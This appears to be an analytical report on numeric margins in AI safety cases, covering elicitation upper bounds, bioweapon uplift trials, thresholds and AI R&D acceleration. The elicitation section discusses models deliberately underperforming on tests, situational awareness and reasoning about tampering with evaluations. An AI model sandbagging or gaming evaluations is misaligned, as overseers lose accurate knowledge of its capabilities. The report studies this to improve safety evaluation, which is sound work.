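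*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for a model at a constant rate each time the human time doubles. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that set its margin as a multiple of the time horizon would get much less protection from the same multiple at short horizons.

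*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest evaluations. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. In one new task, models had to design an evaluation of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 14% if the staff judged 20 designs, or 1% if they judged 300. Elicitation is also harder on tasks like this, because testers need a person's opinion to know whether a new prompt has helped.

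### When a test gives an upper bound

A developer that argues a model is too weak to cause harm needs a score that the model will not exceed in use, not just a good estimate. Redwood Research's post sets out what would have to be true for elicitation to provide such a score. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a stand-in task, gets the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates to the real harm. In the third step, the developer replaces the people and the model it is worried about with versions that are at least as dangerous, and tests those.

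When people stand in for attackers in a test, estimating how much capability the test misses means comparing the two groups' skill and labour. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team is probably larger and more skilled than all such attackers combined. It would not be an adequate stand-in for everyone who can experiment with a model whose weights are public. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. After releasing the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can't withdraw the model.

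The substitution is harder to defend when the model itself may hold back. A developer might train a version that follows every instruction, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Each approach rests on premises that can fail:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The developer has listed every way the model might underperform | The model may copy how a person would do the task when it could do better another way |
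| Training the model to be helpful removes most of these | The model may hold back on only a few tasks, which that training did not include |
| The model would also hold back on the fine-tuning tasks | If the developer splits ten dangerous tasks into two groups of five, the model may hold back on just one task in the test group |
| The training rewards the model's best work | People may be unable to demonstrate that work, or to recognise it |
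| The training removes whatever it penalises | There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may avoid trying the methods that work |

Some of these failures require no deception. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model that works best by trial and error may get worse if its developer fine-tunes it on experts' careful work. The password experiments provide little evidence on this, because their best demonstrations come from a model that already has the ability.

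A developer can avoid the fine-tuning premises by arguing that the model isn't holding back. Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence: that the model can't think of the strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that its performance drops as usual on harder problems. When he wrote, he thought models were barely capable of such reasoning. That evidence has since weakened. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. Testers now look for signs of holding back in the reasoning itself. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR relied partly on a model's review of GPT-5's reasoning, and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, to conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) described exploratory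 work on how well models can reason about tampering with evaluations. The assumed chance that a test detects a dangerous model depends partly on how often such reviews catch a model that is holding back.

Fine-tuning on tasks that closely resemble the test may teach the model a skill it didn't have, while fine-tuning on less similar tasks may leave it still performing below its ability on the test. For an upper bound, the first error is safer because it overstates what the model could do without the fine-tuning. A developer that wants an upper bound should therefore train on tasks close to the test and accept some false alarms, though this may be expensive if a false alarm delays a release.

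In Redwood Research's post, Clymer doesn't ask companies to prove all of this now. He thinks simplified assumptions are acceptable if the company states them clearly and has good reasons for them. He also allows for a safety margin to cover any remaining underperformance, but doesn't say how large it should be.

### Measured and judged uncertainty

Testers can now calculate the random variation in a score, the effect of related questions, and the upper bound on the success rate after a run of failures. METR has shown that they can also roughly estimate the errors in the curve and the human times. When researchers weaken a model on purpose, they can measure how much of its ability testers recover. No one has a comparable way to measure how much better an attacker's methods will be next year, or whether those recovery rates hold for a model that learned by itself to hold back. Even the scoring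 rule can remain a matter of judgement, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

A developer is likely to combine both kinds of number. Suppose its model fails all 60 independent tries. The developer takes the bound of 4.9%, multiplies it by 3 in case someone finds better elicitation, and writes 15% in its safety case. Anyone can check the 4.9% from the number of tries, but the 3 is a default with no better support than Anthropic's sixfold buffer had. A reader who sees only the 15% cannot tell how much of it came from the test.

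## The uplift multiplier for biological weapons

Uplift affected the result of the hypothetical yearly risk calculation more than any other input. A few organisations have tried to measure it for biological weapons. They give two groups the same task, let only one group use an AI model, and divide that group's result by the other's.

Few developers had published a trial like this by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists only one such trial, by Anthropic.

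### Dividing by a small number

Suppose 50 people try a hard task without a model and one succeeds, while three of another 50 succeed with it. The uplift is 3. If one more person in the first group had succeeded, it would be 1.5, and if nobody had, there would be no multiple at all, because dividing by zero gives no answer. The precision depends on the number of successes, not the number of people. When successes are rare, the 95% interval runs from the measured multiple divided by k to the measured multiple times k, where

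k = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

and a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups. With one success and three, k is about 9.6, so the interval runs from 0.3 to 29. To bring k down to 1.5 at the same success rates, the testers would need about 1,550 people in each group.

Testers can avoid this by giving marks for partial work, so that every participant adds some information. But a plan that earns twice the marks isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. Scores also have a ceiling, so if the control group averages 25%, perfect scores in the other group would give an uplift of only 4.

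A high baseline can hide uplift in success rates too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people performed basic procedures. The company found no evidence of uplift, but the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well on every task, so the model had little room to help.

### Anthropic's planning trials

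In 2025, Anthropic reported a planning trial in its system card (the test report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic had run two similar trials for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with employees and one with outsiders.

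| Model tested | Average score without the model | Average score with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (outsiders) | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | About 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (employees) | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | About 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The 2.53 multiplier is less precise than it looks. If the ±13% is the spread among individual participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the multiplier is roughly 1.75 to 3.6. If the ±13% is a 95% margin on the average, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4.

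The grading rubric is another source of uncertainty. When Deloitte later updated it, the measured uplift for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. If the same proportion held for Opus 4, its uplift would have been about 3.5 under the old rubric.

These multiples also compare average scores rather than success rates. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical error, so no plan in either group would have worked as written. The uplift in success rate is therefore undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. With nine people and no successes, the true success rate with the model could still have been as high as 28%, by the same formula that testers use for runs of failures. The averages are also a poor guide to the most capable people, who may matter most. One employee in the earlier trial scored 91%, although even the best plan in that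 trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### The thresholds of 2.8 and 5

Anthropic compared its results with two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic did not label the range between them.

Both numbers, 2.8 and 5, appear in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, where Anthropic attributes them to "further threat analysis" and applies them to a hypothetical "real-world" trial. It then used similar thresholds for written plans, saying this was conservative because written trials are much weaker stand-ins for a real attempt. Neither card shows how the analysis produced the numbers. Anthropic says in both cards that it is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model, which it does not describe.

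In the same month as the Opus 4 card, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) conceded that a figure for this risk could not be based on solid real-world statistics. Anthropic could still judge how large a relative increase would be worrying, but whether 2.8 times the baseline risk is acceptable depends on the baseline. Multiplying by 2.8 raises a one-in-a-million risk to about three in a million, and a 1% risk to 2.8%.

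The claim that the thresholds were conservative is plausible, because a model can probably help more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. A threshold meant for real attempts would therefore trigger early in a written trial. But the ceiling on scores makes a high uplift harder to reach. With a control group at 25%, no model could reach an uplift of 5, and even 2.8 required an average of 70%. Anthropic also had an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means an average score of 80%, the figure it had pre-registered for the earlier trial, the upper threshold was in effect an uplift of 3.2.

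Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 more as a prompt for judgement than as a limit. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This was a sensible reading, since the interval around 2.53 easily includes 2.8. Other evidence also contributed to the decision, including assessments by biosecurity specialists, who saw substantially more risk in parts of the process.

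Anthropic seems to have stopped reporting this comparison soon afterwards. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists automated tests for ASL-3 and the next level up, but no planning trial. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists six biological tests, none of them the planning trial. Once a company has applied the safeguards, it has less reason to repeat the test that triggered them.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's later trials with experts gave uplifts of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, against a pre-registered threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the rise towards 2 and the later dip could both be noise. The paper adds that a model that recognises a trial may underperform in it. Its table lists the 1.82 beside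 Anthropic's decision about safeguards for Opus 4, but that decision was based on a novice trial in which the uplift was 2.53.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and neither is defined by an uplift multiplier. In the April 2026 wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, a model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

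Anthropic has had trouble applying these words. When it released Opus 4.7, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also said that, read literally, "many models already" give the significant help CB-2 describes, and that it would probably revise the wording because it had a different risk in mind. The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

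Anthropic continues to assume that its strong models have reached the lower level, CB-1. According to its *Transparency Hub*, it treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. This default is cautious because Anthropic doesn't have to prove that the model crossed the threshold before applying the safeguards.

The most recent finding on CB-2 is Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not crossed it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos shares its underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block most biology research tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that nobody outside the company knows what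 higher number would have changed it.

The passages he quotes from the system card report uplift as time saved, unlike the planning trials. Graders estimated that specialist teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. If the teams worked for 16 hours, or two working days, that is a speed-up of about 7.5 times. But the quoted figures include no control group, so the speed-up depends on the graders' guess about how long the work would have taken without the model. The graders also gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time saved doesn't show that the teams produced workable plans.

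One theme of MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* is Anthropic's reliance on people to run and grade these tests. The review covers the previous model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also found to be below CB-2.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The planning trials did not settle whether a model helps people do the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented the laboratory skills for making a virus. They had unlimited attempts, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

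The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The uplift multiplier was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result is consistent with a zero or negative effect, but also, barely, with the uplift of 2.53 from Opus 4's planning trial. If the true completion rates were 3% without AI and 7.5% with it, a control group of 76 would have five or more successes about 8% of the time, and an AI group of 77 would have four or fewer nearly a third of the time. If the completion rate without AI were 6.6%, a trial would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 2.5, and about 1,600 in each group for an uplift of 1.4.

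Hong and colleagues learned more from the data by combining all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It gave an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the uplift was above 1. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. These results are fair evidence that AI helped modestly, and they suggest that an uplift of 2.5 is at the high end for laboratory work with the AI models tested, though they don't rule it out.

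Computer-based tests have given much larger multiples. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices answered questions or solved problems in eight sets of tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the hardest. Both studies used models from around the first half of 2025, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. Hong's participants got useful step-by-step instructions for some procedures but often got wrong answers when they needed specific materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

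A developer that needs a default could therefore cite 0.79, 1.42, 2.53 or 4.16, all from serious trials. The laboratory figures come closest to the real task, but they are also the most likely to be out of date. Models have improved since the summer of 2025, and users may have learned to get more from them. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than when novices were using them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give. Uplift trials therefore have an elicitation gap too, because their results depend on how well the participants use the model.

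### From a trial to the chance of an attack

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, put the question in their title shortly after the release of Opus 4. To answer it, somebody has to connect a trial result to an event that has hardly ever happened. Anterola and colleagues write the risk as

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

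An uplift trial provides evidence only about the middle term. It cannot show whether easier access to help would lead more people to try, because the testers recruit the participants and choose their task. If a model doubled the number of attempts and multiplied each attempt's chance of success by 2.5, the risk would rise fivefold.

Even for the middle term, the trial covers only part of the process. Analysts usually divide an attack into stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. If uplift multiplies the chance of success at each stage, the total uplift is the product of the uplifts at every stage. The table shows this with invented probabilities for four stages.

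| Invented case | Planning | Materials | Practical work | Use | Overall chance | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40% | 20% | 1% | 25% | 0.02% | |
| Model makes planning perfect | 100% | 20% | 1% | 25% | 0.05% | 2.5 |
| Model helps tenfold with practical work | 40% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0.2% | 10 |
| Model does both | 100% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0.5% | 25 |

Perfect planning raises the overall chance of success by only 0.03 percentage points, because almost everyone still fails at the practical work. Planning already succeeds 40% of the time, so perfecting it multiplies the overall chance by 2.5. Practical work succeeds only 1% of the time, so improving it could multiply the overall chance by up to 100. A trial that tests only planning could therefore show a large improvement while missing the stage that matters most.

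Analysts who use the multiplication rule may also be tempted to apply one measured uplift several times. If a developer applies an uplift of 2.5 once to the whole process, the overall chance rises from 0.02% to 0.05%. If the developer applies it to each of the four stages instead, the combined uplift is 2.5⁴, or about 39, and the chance rises to 0.78%. The planning trial provides no evidence about which calculation is right.

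The rule is exact only if each stage's probability refers to people who have already passed the earlier stages. Suppose 100 people attempt two tasks. Without a model, 40 finish the first, and five experts among them also finish the second. With a model, 80 finish the first, but only the same five finish the second. A tester who studies each task separately, using new participants with the same mix of skills, finds an uplift of 2 on the first and 1 on the second, and multiplies them to get 2. The true uplift for the whole sequence is 1, because the 40 additional people who finish the first task with the model all fail the second.

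Hong's results give a rough check on this. The statistical model estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, which would multiply to about 2.9 over three tasks. The same model estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This doesn't prove that the rule fails, because the typical task is hypothetical and the estimates are uncertain. But it shows how far wrong an analyst can go by multiplying average uplifts that researchers did not measure stage by stage.

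Other simplifications understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers can get through some stages in more than one way. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, someone who can try both has a 19% chance, and an analyst who counts only one route will underestimate that chance. They also argue that the practical stages may get easier, because design software and laboratory automation are taking over some of the skilled work. An estimate that relies on one nearly impossible stage has to be revised whenever that stage gets easier.

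Analysts can check a comparable calculation for cyberattacks against records of real break-ins. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few sophisticated attempts at biological attacks to check any of the three terms. They therefore regard the stage probabilities as structured expert opinion, which analysts can combine in a simulation but cannot test against outcomes.

### "Significant" help and stated multiples

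Given how little supports the numbers, a company might reasonably prefer words. The lower biological thresholds of the three largest developers, as Anterola and colleagues reproduce them, have no uplift figures:

| Company | Help that triggers the threshold | Who receives it | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds | Tools available in 2023, in its 2025 tests |
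| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | People with low to medium resources | None in the threshold itself |

These definitions sound alike, and Anterola and colleagues think the shared meaning could become a common standard. But the companies have applied them differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its threshold, although it said it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic did the same with Opus 4. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's threshold. Gemini may have been less helpful in biology, or Google may have interpreted "uplift" more strictly. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies haven't said how much help counts as uplift.

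The problem extends beyond biology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a company can decide after the test what the result means.

Anthropic's uplift limit of 2.8 had weak support but, like its old three-month testing deadline, it gave outsiders something to check. They could see that the company had acted on a result slightly below that limit, and work out that a score ceiling made the higher limit of 5 unreachable. But people can mistake a stated number for a finding. An uplift of 2.7 would not have been safe merely because it was below 2.8, especially when a new grading rubric could change a result by more than a quarter.

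Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that accounts for uncertainty. It would trigger if the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift in the chance of success exceeded a pre-registered value, such as 2, and the uplift came from the stages that limit success. They say nobody yet has the stage-by-stage estimates needed to apply it.

Hong's figure of 1.42 for a typical task shows how strict such a rule might be. If the uncertainty around it is roughly lognormal, the 90th percentile is about 2.1, just over the limit, even though the best estimate is well below it. A larger trial with the same average result would bring the 90th percentile under the limit and allow the model to pass, so developers would have a reason to pay for better measurement.

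## The speed-up multiplier for AI research

AI developers also worry about uplift inside their own companies. If models speed up the research that produces better models, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for when AI-assisted research causes a lasting doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Speed-ups from other sources, such as buying more chips, don't count. To argue that it is below such a threshold, a developer needs a multiplier for the whole company's progress. The easiest number to get is its staff's opinion of how much faster they work, which can be very different from that multiplier.

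### Expected, believed and measured speed

METR tested opinions of this kind in a randomized trial in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job in two.

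The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
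| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown was 2% to 39% more time. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with or without AI. But even after many hours with the tools, they mistook the slowdown for a speed-up, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

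Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. The evidence on whether poor elicitation contributed was unclear.

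The trial was small, the programmers reported their own times, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these programmers. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown doesn't tell us how AI affects speed today. The programmers' misjudgement of the speed-up is more relevant, though nobody knows whether people still overestimate it by the same factor.

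### Why the second trial was inconclusive

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR called this very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and thought the true effect was probably larger.

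By then, many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. This can make the measured speed-up too low. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a speed-up of about 1.7. If she submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will find no speed-up.

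METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, set tasks, and designs in which each person works either with AI or without it throughout. The last design would stop people from holding back tasks but might make it even harder to recruit them. Such trials get harder to run as the tools become more useful, so developers may have the least reliable measurements when the multiplier is highest.

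### From one person to a whole company

Even an accurate measurement of personal speed would need several conversions. The first uses Amdahl's law, which computer engineers devised for machines with several processors. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

When 80% of the work goes four times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the original time, so the overall speed-up is 2.5. If that 80% goes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is still only about 3.6. It can never exceed 5, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before.

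| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

The share f refers to working time before AI. In the example with 80% and a factor of four, the unchanged work grows from a fifth of the working day to half. If a manager asks staff today how much of their time goes on work that AI doesn't speed up, they will say half. Putting 50% into the formula gives a speed-up of 1.6 instead of the correct 2.5.

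According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, and the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for the same chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat research effort as a combination of human labour, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. If a company spends its money efficiently, the weight of each input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a constant weight of one third,

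research effort multiplier = (staff multiplier)^(1/3)

so staff who work four times faster raise research effort only 1.6-fold, and doubling it through labour alone would take an eightfold speed-up. The true figure is lower if labour is of little use without more chips, and higher if clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

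Models also improve because developers train them with more computation. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year, while training computation grows four- to fivefold. Together these raise effective compute about 13.5-fold a year. If capabilities rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their pace requires squaring that yearly growth factor, to about 180. If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve about 40-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 3.4 times their old pace on the logarithmic scale.

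The table below combines these steps, on the assumption that algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. Anthropic's employees have reported the staff multipliers of 4 and 12.

| Staff multiplier | Weight of labour | Research effort | Pace of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One third | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | One half | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 | One third | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 12 | One half | 3.5 | 2.0 |

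A company whose staff are 12 times as productive could be well below a twofold threshold or just on it, depending on whether labour has a weight of a third or a half. Nobody has good data on that weight for a company where AI does much of the research. The calculation also omits any work by AI agents that no employee counts as part of their own output.

The remaining assumption is that the extra work is as valuable as the old work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks easier. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of two days by hand, which is a large speed-up, but she might never have thought the display worth two days. The workers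 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the multiples from Anthropic's staff, though the survey covered academics and founders as well as engineers.

### What companies got from the extra code

Two large studies published in 2026 followed the output of programmers outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told his engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged (a pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review). Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the order to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier figure.

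Some of this rise did not come from developers' own use of AI. He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they started using AI, and with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate was a multiple of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Because the developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, no method fully separates the effect of the tools from the effect of being keen to use them.

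There was little sign that the engineers had gamed the target, since their pull requests got larger and they fixed more bugs and added more features. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, although reversals are a crude measure of quality. If an AI developer gained speed in the same way, its multiplier would partly reflect less human checking, and other parts of its safety case might depend on that checking.

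Adopting AI raised output by 44% in software repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not distinguishable from zero. METR's 2025 trial used mature projects, which may partly explain why it found a slowdown while other studies found higher figures.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. With autonomous coding agents, coding activity was 180% higher, or 2.8 times the level without AI. MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total app use did not rise.

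Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so one is a poor replacement for the other. Amdahl's law is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, so their estimate implies an even tighter limit. If we assume equal weights for AI and people in the standard formula, unlimited AI effort could double output at an elasticity of 0.5 but would raise it by only 26% at 0.25.

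Neither study covers an AI laboratory. The fall from 180% to 30% is good evidence that coding activity is a poor proxy for finished output, but a developer can't use the same ratio to discount its own research. A software company needs customers to want its product, while a laboratory can use an improvement in training as soon as it works.

### The twofold threshold in practice

Anthropic has acknowledged that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and argued in *When AI builds itself* that measuring it requires direct evidence from within the companies. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's February risk report, lists internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among the private evidence METR received.

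In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. Its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and external testing was consistent with that. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is not strong evidence that the true figure was below 2.

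On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of an 11-week investigation. METR's researchers saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The main finding, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores were measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and judged that AI had caused most of it. thezvi gives a wider range for METR's overall conclusion, about 1.3 to 3, presumably to account for more than the scatter in the scores.

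The words "most of it" matter for a threshold that counts only acceleration caused by AI. If AI caused more than half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its own multiplier was between 1.45 and 1.9, which is below the threshold of 2. If the true total were 2.8, the same reasoning would give a range of 1.9 to 2.8, which includes values both below and above the threshold. Anthropic might therefore have estimated the total pace correctly and still not have known whether AI's contribution had reached the threshold.

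METR's estimate also tests the conversion from staff speed to company progress. In April, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times faster. With labour at a third of research effort, the conversion gives a pace of 1.2. This is close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, by thezvi's account, and well below METR's 1.9. By the autumn, staff had reported a multiplier of 12, but even that converts to only 1.5, and it did not apply for most of the year. The conversion may give labour too little weight or leave out what agents do on their own. The benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might speed up progress mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and benchmarks contain many of those. In either case, a developer that had cited bottlenecks to argue that it was far below the threshold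 would have been too confident.

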